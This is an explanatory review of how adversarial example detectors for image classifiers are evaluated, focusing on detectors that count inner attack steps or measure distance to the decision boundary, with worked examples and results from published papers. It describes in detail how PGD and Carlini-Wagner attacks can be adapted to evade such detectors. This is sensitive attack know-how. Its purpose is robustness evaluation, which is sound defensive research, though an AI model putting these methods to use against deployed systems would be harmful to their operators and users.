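# Evaluating adversarial example detectors that count attack steps or use other non-smooth tests

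## Adversarial examples, detectors and what an attack on both must achieve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, a neural network may label a photograph of a truck as a frog after changes too small to see. Training networks to resist such inputs has proved hard, so many researchers have instead tried to reject them with a detector, a second test that runs alongside the classifier. Some detectors attack each incoming image and count the steps needed to change the classifier's answer. The idea is that adversarial images tend to lie closer to a change of answer than ordinary ones. Most attacks on neural networks depend on gradients, and a step count has no useful gradient, so the standard attacks may fail against such a detector whether or not it is effective.

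### The classifier and the limits on the attacker

A classifier f takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and computes a raw score for each class. These scores are called logits and written Z(x). The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The logit margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible images where the top two logits tie, so a tiny change to the image can change the prediction.

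Most limits on the attacker use one of two measures of distance. L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These limits are a poor match for what real attackers can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend them by arguing that a system that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They add that an attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the limit stated in the claim.

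An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer t, chosen in advance, which is considerably harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks conventionally run targeted ones and papers proposing defences test against untargeted ones, because in each case that is the stronger result. Success rates from the two kinds of paper are therefore not directly comparable.

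### Two standard attacks

Many evaluations start from projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Starting from a random point near the original image, it repeats one update:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)) )

Here L is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the true label y a low probability. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The sign step keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel value that always moves the same way from its original level reaches the limit after four steps, and further steps in that direction have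 no effect. For an L2 limit, the attack instead scales the gradient to unit length and projects the image back into a ball of radius ε around the original. A targeted version uses the loss on the target label t and subtracts its gradient.

Confidence in PGD rests largely on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But the experiment used the ordinary loss of ordinary networks, so it gives little reason to trust PGD against a detector whose output has no usable gradient.

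PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the worst error within it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* goes the other way and looks for the smallest change that produces the error. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, so it is negative once the classifier outputs t. The constant c sets the trade-off between staying close to the original image and reaching the target class. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while too large a value changes the image more than necessary. A binary search finds a suitable value.

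The loss uses logits rather than probabilities because the gradient of a probability-based loss can change too much between the original image and the adversarial example for any single c to suit both. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. They tried seven losses, and the quality of the resulting adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst.

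The confidence parameter κ sets the logit margin that the attack optimises for. At κ = 0, a larger margin brings no benefit once the target class's logit equals the highest other logit, so the result usually sits just across the decision boundary. Larger values push the image deeper into the target class but require a larger change to it. When Carlini and Wagner later tested a defence that blurs each image before classifying it, 80% of the κ = 0 examples stopped working, while high-confidence examples with about three times the distortion still worked. A detector that flags images close to the boundary, as step-counting detectors do, may likewise catch the κ = 0 examples and miss the high-confidence ones.

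### The detector and its error rates

A detector g gives each input x a score g(x) and rejects x when the score exceeds a threshold φ. If the detector counts attack steps and treats a low count as suspicious, g(x) is the negative of the count. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. Lowering φ raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input.

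Accuracy alone doesn't show how a detector's errors divide between missed adversarial examples and rejected clean images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects clean images, but useless if it rejects many of them. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

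The AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier's answers. They set its thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out clean images, which gave false positive rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on test data. Under a PGD attack aimed at both networks on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 79%, but the detection rate was only 39% at a 5% false positive rate and 22% at 1%. The AUC can also fall below 50%, which is chance level. When they attacked four other detectors' scores directly, it fell to about 3% or lower, because the attack had made the adversarial images look more ordinary than the clean ones.

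### Joint success

An attack on a classifier and detector together succeeds on an image only if three things are true of the same altered image x′:

1. The classifier gets it wrong: its answer on x′ differs from y (or, for a targeted attack, equals t).
2. The detector accepts it: g(x′) ≤ φ.
3. The change is within the limit: the distance from x to x′ is at most ε.

An attack must fool the classifier and evade the detector on the same image, so separate success rates for the two are not enough. An attack that fools the classifier on half the images and evades the detector only on the other half has a joint success rate of zero. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports the share of all attempts that meet every condition, with the false positive rate fixed at a value such as 5%. A score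 of 94% could mean that the classifier erred on every image and the detector caught 6% of them, or that the classifier erred on 94% and the detector caught none.

Some papers measure success only over images that the classifier already misclassifies. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's bypass rate, for example, is the share of those images that the detector accepts. In their experiments at least 96% of targeted attacks fooled the classifier, so the bypass rate is close to joint success. If an attack fooled the classifier only half the time and the detector accepted 90% of those images, the bypass rate would be 90% and joint success 45%. The choice of perturbation limit matters at least as much as the choice of denominator. Their detector, trained on L∞ attacks, accepted 57% of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and 96% of the examples from a Carlini-Wagner-style attack at an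 L2 limit of 3.0.

Adding a detector also changes the kind of problem the attacker has to solve. The distance limit is easy to enforce because the allowed images form a simple convex set that is easy to project onto. Misclassification is a non-linear condition, and nobody can project onto the set of images that a network gets wrong because that set has no simple shape. PGD therefore optimises for misclassification and keeps only the distance limit as a constraint. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that this approach can handle only one non-linear condition, and evading a detector adds a second. Whichever of the two the attacker optimises, the other remains as a constraint that standard gradient descent cannot handle directly. Attackers usually optimise a weighted sum of the two losses instead, but the weight can be hard to choose.

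### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, because the attacker does not know that the detector exists. An attacker who knows everything about both the classifier and the detector, including their trained parameters, can design an adaptive attack for that particular defence. In the intermediate case, the attacker knows the type of detector but not its parameters, so they train a substitute and hope that examples made against it will also evade the real detector.

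In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tried all three kinds of attacker on ten detection methods from seven papers. Some methods used a second neural network, others a statistical test on pixels or on the classifier's internal activations, and others blurring or randomness. Six of the ten did much worse against strong oblivious attacks than their inventors had believed. One had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of examples from their own attack, while rejecting 28% of clean images. Their full-knowledge attacks bypassed all ten. One detector, a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial inputs, had stopped 98.5% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The full-knowledge attack beat it every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

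Full knowledge has since become the standard setting for claims of robustness. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Another is that a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, whereas resisting only an ignorant attacker proves little. Carlini and Wagner included oblivious attacks in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even there. Carlini and colleagues report that the two came to regret not saying so plainly, and discourage citing the study in support of the oblivious setting.

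The standard lets a defender keep a secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, accept that defenders might withhold somewhat more, but would give the attacker at least the model architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the system.

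### When an attack fails

Knowing everything about a detector does not guarantee a good attack on it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading conferences. The developers had tested almost all of these with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak even though the developers fully understood their own defences.

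The 2017 study gives a small example of this. One of the ten detectors runs the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and rejects images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first full-knowledge attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples, because their loss used probabilities and no value of the constant c worked well. They replaced it with the sum of ordinary logit losses over several fixed copies of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes to the images than an attack on an undefended network would, so the detector had some value, though far less than the first attempt suggested.

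An attack's joint success can depend heavily on how much weight it gives the detector. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) attacked their own detector, which combines three signals from a fixed image classifier. They used 40 steps of PGD at an L∞ limit of 4/255. On Swin-T, one of their four networks, joint success at a 5% false positive rate was 16.3% when the attack ignored the detector and 99.3% when it gave the detector a suitable weight. Joint success was 31.0% with four times that weight and 21.6% with eight times, so the detector would have looked fairly strong if they had tried only the heaviest weight. The attacker's knowledge and the number of steps were the same in all three weighted runs.

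Theory also gives a reason for suspicion when a detector seems to do very well. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier similarly robust to changes of size ε/2. Roughly, the classifier takes an altered image, searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust detector accepts only correctly labelled images. The search is far too slow to use, but it turns a claim about detection into a claim about classification, where results are easier to judge. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

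None of this rules out a strong detector. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. A strong detector and a weak attack can both produce a low success rate, so whenever an attack fails, the evaluator has to find out which one is responsible.

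## How detectors count attack steps

A step-counting detector never sees an image's true label, so the attack it runs on each image works against whatever answer the classifier gives. This inner attack is separate from the attack that an evaluator runs on the whole defence. If x₀ = x is the incoming image and x₁, x₂, … are the images that the inner attack produces, the step count is

K(x) = min{ n : f(xₙ) ≠ f(x) }

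For a targeted inner attack, K is the first n at which f(xₙ) equals the chosen class.

The step count K is only a rough measure of distance to the decision boundary, because it also depends on the step size and the update rule. K needs a cap too. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, a 2025 paper on reducing PGD's computation, reports that successful attacks often need fewer than 10 steps, while some images need thousands. When PGD cannot find an adversarial example within an L∞ limit, it often falls into a cycle, and more steps would not help. The designer has to choose a verdict for images whose predicted label has not changed by the cap. The designer may also have to add the step counting, since the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries runs every step without checking for success.

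### Rejecting images that take too many steps

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined step counts with a noise test. Their detector computes three numbers for each image and rejects it if any one of them is above its threshold:

- C1 is the change in the classifier's output under random noise, Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁. Here h(x) is the list of class probabilities, and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.
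- C2t is K_t, the number of steps that a targeted PGD attack needs to reach a randomly chosen class.
- C2u is K_u, the number of steps that an untargeted PGD attack needs to reach any other class.

Yu and colleagues expect natural images to score low on all three, meaning that the images lie close to a decision boundary yet resist noise. Both can be true because images have so many dimensions. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. With values between 0 and 1, noise at σ = 0.1 moves the image a total L2 distance of about 39, but this movement is spread over every direction and is typically only about 0.1 in any one of them. If the nearest boundary is roughly flat and lies at a distance of 1, noise will almost never cross it, while an attack that follows the gradient moves directly toward it.

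An adversarial image should fail one test or the other. If the attacker stops just past the boundary, noise will often push the image back into its original class, and Δ will be large. The attacker can avoid this by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, but then the inner attack needs more steps to get it out again.

Yu and colleagues plotted this trade-off over 400 attack steps for 1,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the attack ignored the detector, Δ stayed high enough to separate adversarial from clean images perfectly, while K_t was about the same for both. They then added a penalty on Δ to the attack's loss. After about 100 steps Δ reached the clean range, and it later fell below it. K_t began to rise at almost the same point, and by step 400 its range barely overlapped with the clean range.

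The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Its ranges run from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so they leave out 60% of the images in each group. The attack also had no term for K_t, so the plot shows what happens to the step count when the attacker ignores it, not whether an image can pass both tests. Yu and colleagues then attacked all three tests with a differentiable substitute for the counts, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke the detector by other means.

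The detector did well against oblivious attackers, at least for small changes. At an L∞ limit of 0.03 (about 8/255) and a 5% false positive rate, it caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of examples from an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss. At a limit of 0.1, the rates were 89.6% and 57.0%. Feature Squeezing, an older detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after simple image transformations, caught 57.2% and 1.4% at that limit. Yu and colleagues note that the Carlini-Wagner loss moves images much farther past the boundary, which probably explains why the noise test missed so many of them.

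An attack's step count can track an image's distance from the decision boundary only loosely, as the settings of the inner attacks show. For ImageNet, the targeted attack used a step size of 0.005 and at most 200 steps, while the untargeted attack used a step size of 0.2 and at most 1,000 steps. Both had to stay within 0.03 of the incoming image. The untargeted attack needed a larger step size and more steps because the classifier is almost certain about many clean images, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tiny. In the update Yu and colleagues give, the step is proportional to the gradient, not to its sign, so a tiny gradient gives a tiny step. K_u can therefore be high even for an image quite near a boundary. The untargeted count also made the detector slow, taking 4.5 of the about five seconds needed to process a clean ImageNet image.

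The untargeted count was useless on CIFAR-10 because clean images needed too many steps. The other assumptions also held less well there. The classifier could tolerate noise only at σ = 0.01, and Yu and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10's much smaller images lie relatively farther from the boundary. They recommend the detector only where natural images resist noise and lie close to a boundary.

### Rejecting images that take too few steps

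Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, expect the opposite, that an adversarial image should be easier to attack than a clean one. They argue that training pushes the decision boundary away from clean images, while attackers want small changes and so tend to stop just after crossing it. Their detector, A2D, rejects images that take too few steps to attack.

They first checked this with CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer. They scored 100 clean images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with adversarial versions from four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) greedily changes the pixels with the most influence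 on the answer, a few at a time. The fourth was Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). In *Attack as Detection*, a 2024 extension of A2D, Zhao, Chen and colleagues repeated the MNIST measurement with a newly trained network and default attack settings. These are the average untargeted scores:

| Images | Clean | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 | 3.557 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.0004 |
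| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 0.385 | 0.274 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| MNIST, 2024 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

Clean images scored higher than adversarial examples in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied widely. On MNIST, clean images scored 33 times as high as FGSM examples in 2021 and about twice as high in 2024. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.4 and the confidence intervals overlapped. The tendency of clean images to score higher looks reliable for these attacks, but the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the network and the attack settings.

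CLEVER is too slow to run on every input. The untargeted score took about 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, so A2D instead measures how much work an attack takes. Zhao and colleagues tried eight inner attacks on MNIST. FGSM was unsuitable because it always takes one step. C&W gave unstable results because its binary search can stall, and a local search attack failed too often. They kept four attacks that cover three measures of distance: BIM with an L∞ limit, a version of BIM for L2 distance, JSMA, which limits the number of changed pixels, and a decision-based attack that uses only the predicted class. They first compared running times, then switched to step counts, which don't depend on the hardware. They also made both versions of BIM stop at the first success and raised the cap from 10 steps to 500.

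For the decision-based attack, K instead counts the steps the attack takes to get close to the input. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already places in another class and moves it towards the input while keeping the classifier's answer wrong. A2D stops the attack when the mean squared difference between the two images falls below 0.02. K should be smaller if a boundary is nearby.

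A2D turns the counts into a verdict in one of two ways. The nearest-neighbour rule needs examples of both kinds. Zhao and colleagues stored the counts of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, found the 100 stored counts closest to that of the incoming image, and rejected it if most of them came from adversarial images. The Z-score rule needs only clean images. It computes

z = (K − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of K over clean images, after a transformation if the counts are far from normally distributed. It rejects the image if z is below −1.28, which gives a 10% false positive rate. If clean images needed 100 steps on average with a standard deviation of 30, for example, A2D would reject any image that changed class within 61 steps.

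Neither rule is likely to reject an input with a very high count. The Z-score rule has no upper threshold. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the stored examples with the closest counts will be mostly clean, unless the store includes adversarial examples from deep inside the wrong class.

Both rules extend to several inner attacks. The nearest-neighbour version compares lists of four counts instead of single counts. The Z-score version takes a vote, and in the main experiments it accepted an image if at least two of the four detectors did, so an attacker had to get past only two. The nearest-neighbour ensemble had an average accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet. It beat each individual detector on the first two datasets, but on ImageNet the detector that used only the L2 version of BIM did slightly better, at 95.1%.

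All these tests used oblivious attacks. The next table gives the AUC with BIM as the inner attack. Zhao and colleagues took their classifiers and attacks from earlier detection papers, so CIFAR-10 appears twice and some combinations are missing. The DeepFool attack repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it.

| Attack on the classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10, first classifier | CIFAR-10, second classifier | ImageNet |
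|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.2% | 71.2% | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 86.4% | – | – |
| JSMA | 99.2% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| C&W | 100.0% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 97.3% |

A2D detected FGSM examples poorly on the first CIFAR-10 classifier. The other three inner attacks did even worse, with AUCs between 65% and 70%, while an older detector based on the classifier's internal activations reached 79%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result to the classifier, which was only 80.3% accurate. They say its clean images were easy to attack too, so their step counts were close to those of the adversarial images. A2D's better result on the second classifier supports this explanation, though the attack settings may also have differed. FGSM may also be part of the reason, because it takes one step of fixed length and doesn't try to stop at the boundary.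 On CIFAR-10, its examples had CLEVER scores about eight times as high as BIM's. If FGSM did contribute, A2D was already missing images somewhat past the boundary, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

### Measuring how far a second attack moves the image

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, measure distance instead of counting steps. They run a second Carlini-Wagner attack on the incoming image and reject the image if the attack moves it only a short distance. The idea goes back to two papers Worzyk and Kramer published in 2018. Rottmann and colleagues added a proof that, under certain assumptions, this test perfectly separates attacked from clean images as the number of iterations in the first attack goes to infinity.

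The proof covers the L2 attack with the confidence parameter κ set to zero, on a network that is linear within each of a finite number of regions, such as a ReLU network. The proof has three steps.

1. Once the classifier changes its answer, the first attack's penalty for keeping the original one drops to zero. Only the distance term is left, and it pulls the image back towards the original. A successful attack can therefore settle only on the boundary itself, at some point x*. This requires a large enough penalty weight and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.
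2. Suppose the attacker stops at a distance r from x*. Rottmann and colleagues show that the second attack then never goes more than 3r from x*. They assume that everything within 3r of x* lies in the linear regions that meet there, that the gradient of the penalty is not zero inside those regions, and that no edge between regions runs along the decision boundary. The second attack must also start with small enough steps, use a large enough penalty weight and stop as soon as it crosses.
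3. As the first attack runs longer, r shrinks to zero, and so does the distance that the second attack covers. A random clean image has no chance of lying exactly on the boundary, so its distance stays positive. The AUC therefore tends to 100%.

The detection method depends on the attack converging to the boundary. If κ is above zero, the attack converges some distance past the boundary, which the second attack then has to cover. Rottmann and colleagues set κ to zero to match their theory and left other values to future work, though they expected some trace of the attack to remain detectable at those values. They explicitly do not claim that the detector cannot be bypassed. The proof also uses step sizes and penalty weights that depend on quantities such as r, which a defender cannot know for an incoming image. They could calculate these settings for a two-dimensional toy problem, but had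 to use standard ones on real images.

The detector still worked well with those settings. When both attacks minimised L2 distance, the AUC was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. At the most accurate threshold on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96.1% of attacked images and rejected 3.8% of clean ones. Rottmann and colleagues also paired attacks that minimised different distances. The best AUC, 99.73%, came from ImageNet images altered by an L∞ attack and re-attacked by an L0 attack, which minimises the number of changed pixels. The worst, 89.2%, came from CIFAR-10 images altered by an L0 attack and re-attacked by an L∞ attack.

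They conclude that the more efficiently an attack minimises its changes, the easier it is to detect this way. This helps against an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. But under the usual threat model, the attacker only has to stay within a fixed limit and gains nothing by making a smaller change.

### Why the two tests point in opposite directions

Yu and colleagues reject images with high step counts, while Zhao and colleagues reject images with low ones. Both can be right because they use the count to catch different adversarial images.

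| Detector | What it measures | When it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Change under noise, and steps to a random class and to any other class | Any value is too high |
| A2D (Zhao and colleagues) | Steps taken by up to four inner attacks | The count is too low |
| Rottmann and colleagues | Distance covered by a second attack | The distance is too short |

A2D rejects an adversarial image that has barely crossed the boundary, because its step count is low. Yu and colleagues' detector catches such images with a noise test and needs the step count only for images far enough past the boundary to resist noise. A2D has no noise test, so it uses the count to catch the shallow images, and the deep ones can get through. Its developers knew this, and when they tested A2D against informed attackers, they added adversarial training or a separate detector for large changes.

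The two papers also differ on clean images, which Yu and colleagues place near the boundary and Zhao and colleagues place far from it. These judgements are relative, and they are consistent if clean images usually lie farther from the boundary than an adversarial image that has just crossed it, but nearer than one that an attacker has pushed deep into the wrong class.

In the plot by Yu and colleagues, images from the oblivious attack had about the same K_t as clean images, which seems to conflict with A2D's reliance on adversarial images having lower counts. The difference probably comes from the class that the inner attack aims for. The easiest class to reach from a fresh adversarial image is usually its original one. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Rottmann and colleagues, the second attack returned 99.94% of images to their original class after an untargeted L2 attack, and 73% after a targeted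 one. A2D uses untargeted inner attacks wherever it can, and these can return an image to its original class. K_t counts the steps to a random class, which may be no closer than it was before the first attack. The CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Clean images scored 4.8 times as high as adversarial ones for a change to any class, but only 2.9 times as high for a change to the least likely class.

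Yu and colleagues' running times for their untargeted count also agree with A2D. The count took 4.5 seconds for clean ImageNet images and 0.14 seconds for PGD examples, which suggests that the adversarial images changed class much sooner. However, their adaptive attack included a term meant to lower this count, so ordinary adversarial behaviour probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

An evaluator therefore has to establish which values of K a detector accepts before choosing an attack. The paper's description of the intuition is not enough, because some designs treat images close to the boundary as suspicious and others treat them as normal. The surest way is to run the detector's own inner attack, with its exact settings, on clean images and see where the threshold falls in the distribution of counts. The evaluator also has to check how the detector handles an image that reaches the cap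 without changing class. Such an image fails the test of Yu and colleagues, whereas Zhao and colleagues suggest accepting it as clean.

The accepted range determines what the attack has to aim for. Against A2D, a higher κ alone may raise the count enough. Against the detector of Yu and colleagues, the image must be far enough from the decision boundary to resist noise but close enough to keep the counts low. Sometimes a step or two decides whether the detector accepts the image. With BIM as the inner attack on ImageNet, A2D set its threshold at two, and clean images took an average of four queries to the classifier, while adversarial ones took one.

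### Later detectors

Few recent detectors of adversarial images count steps. Most of those that Vashagh and Razavi-Far review use a score based on the classifier's internal responses. Detectors for related problems still use distance to the decision boundary, and they too differ in whether they flag small or large distances.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues extended A2D to backdoored images, which contain a trigger, such as a small stamp, that someone has trained the network to associate with a chosen class. Because the trigger has to work on many different images, backdoored images tend to be harder to attack than clean ones, and the detector treats this difficulty as the warning sign. The inner attack would need a great many steps to succeed on them, so the detector runs a fixed number of steps and examines the network's hidden layers instead of counting steps to success. *MDTD* (2023), which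 also detects backdoored images, estimates the smallest change δ that alters the classifier's answer. It fits a normal distribution with mean μ to the distances of a few clean images and rejects the input if |δ − μ| is more than a set number of standard deviations. An attacker can't evade this test just by moving an image farther from the decision boundary, because the distance has to end up close to the clean average.

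Some newer methods measure the distance without counting steps. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the A2D team) describes a detector for systems that pool readings from several radio sensors to decide whether a channel is free. The detector estimates the direction of the nearest boundary from a theoretical model and finds the crossing point by binary search. It then compares the distribution of distances for a series of inputs with that of the training data, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It typically caught 97% to 99% of attacks with at most 1% false alarms. But because it evaluates a series of inputs together, attacking one input at a time would not test it properly.

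*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) detects inputs unlike the training data by using a formula for their distance to the decision boundary in the space of the network's internal features. The formula's results differed by less than 1.5% from those of a Carlini-Wagner attack, which took about a second per image for each class. Unlike a step count, such a formula may provide a useful gradient, so an evaluator should check how a detector computes the distance before assuming that gradient attacks will fail.

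Marro's 2022 thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, proposed a general defence called Counter-Attack, which estimates an input's distance from the decision boundary to decide whether the model is robust at that input. It can guarantee detection only under specific assumptions.

The most recent method in this line, from *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), uses the second attack to correct the classifier's answer. It takes images that a separate detector has flagged, attacks them until the answer changes, and returns the new answer as the likely original label. Because it treats every input as adversarial, it needs neither a threshold nor a cap. It had trouble with images that black-box attacks had left some distance from the boundary, and with targeted attacks towards classes that the classifier had rated unlikely. In both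 cases, the class across the nearest boundary may not be the correct one.

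## Why a step count gives an attacker no useful gradient

The step count K is a whole number, so it cannot change gradually. If an image needs 7 inner steps to change class, almost any image very close to it also needs 7. K is therefore constant over regions of image space and jumps at the borders between them. Its gradient is zero inside each region and undefined on the borders, which are so thin that an attack almost never lands on one.

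Suppose an evaluator attacks A2D, which rejects images with low step counts, by adding a term λK to the loss that PGD maximises. The new term has zero gradient, so PGD takes the same steps as it would without the term, whatever the value of λ. The evaluator has therefore run an oblivious attack, even though the detector appears in the code. In Gursoy and Mansard's experiments, by contrast, the weight on the detector made a great difference.

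Small changes to an input usually leave a classifier's predicted label unchanged, just as they do K. Attacks on classifiers work because they use the logits, which change smoothly and show which input changes bring the label closer to switching. A step counter outputs no such quantity, so the attacker has to construct one, known as a surrogate loss, or do without gradients. Estimating the gradient by trial doesn't help much either. If an attacker nudged each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and reran the detector each time, nearly all the nudges would leave K unchanged.

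### Differentiating the inner attack

An attacker might instead try to differentiate the inner attack itself, one step at a time. Four operations get in the way:

- **Sign.** A small change to the image usually leaves the sign of every gradient entry as it was, so the derivative of this operation is zero except where a sign flips.
- **Clipping.** Once a pixel value reaches the limit, it no longer depends on the steps that took it there.
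- **Change of top class.** The test for success compares logits and returns only yes or no.
- **Early stopping.** The attack ends at the first success, so the length of the calculation itself changes in jumps.

Yu and colleagues removed the sign, but that still leaves a long chain of updates to differentiate. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied defences that run an optimiser on every input and warned that gradients can vanish or explode over many iterations.

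The calculation is also slow, because each step of the evaluator's attack requires a full inner attack. Yu and colleagues' caps for ImageNet allow 1,200 inner steps in total, so an evaluator who runs 100 steps may need 120,000 gradient computations for the detector alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that trying 1,000 candidate images against this detector took several minutes per adversarial example.

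*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a slow attack inconveniences the evaluator but doesn't make the defence more robust. The slowest of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested took 518 times as long as the plain classifier. Its developers had reported 51.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced this to 3.7%.

### A linear example

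We can work out K by hand for a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers. Let the logit margin of the predicted class be m(x) = w · x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel value. The decision boundary is where m = 0. Its L∞ distance from x is m/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and its L2 distance is m/‖w‖₂.

Take first an inner attack with signed steps of size α. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that lowers the margin, so the margin falls by α‖w‖₁ every time. Leaving aside clipping and exact ties,

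K = ⌈ m / (α‖w‖₁) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is simply the L∞ distance measured in steps. If each step lowers the margin by 0.8, K is 3 for every margin between 1.6 and 2.4. An attacker at a margin of 2 who needs a count of 4 has to get past 2.4, and K gives no sign of progress on the way.

Now remove the sign and let the inner attack follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss away from the predicted class. With two classes this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is −w/(1 + eᵐ). One step therefore changes the margin to

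mₙ₊₁ = mₙ − α‖w‖₂² / (1 + e^mₙ)

The more confident the classifier is, the smaller the step. If α‖w‖₂² = 1, the first step lowers the margin by 0.12 from a margin of 2, but by only 0.000045 from a margin of 10. Treating the small steps as continuous motion gives the approximate count:

K ≈ ∫₀ᵐ (1 + eᵘ) du = m + eᵐ − 1

This comes to about 8 steps at a margin of 2 and 22,000 at a margin of 10. The approximation is slightly low for large steps, and the actual update takes 10 steps from a margin of 2. The boundary is five times as far away at a margin of 10, but reaching it takes more than 2,000 times as many steps.

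A targeted attack behaves differently, even though it crosses the same boundary when there are two classes. Its loss, log(1 + eᵐ), is steep when the target class is unlikely. Each step lowers the margin m by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is almost 1 when m is large.

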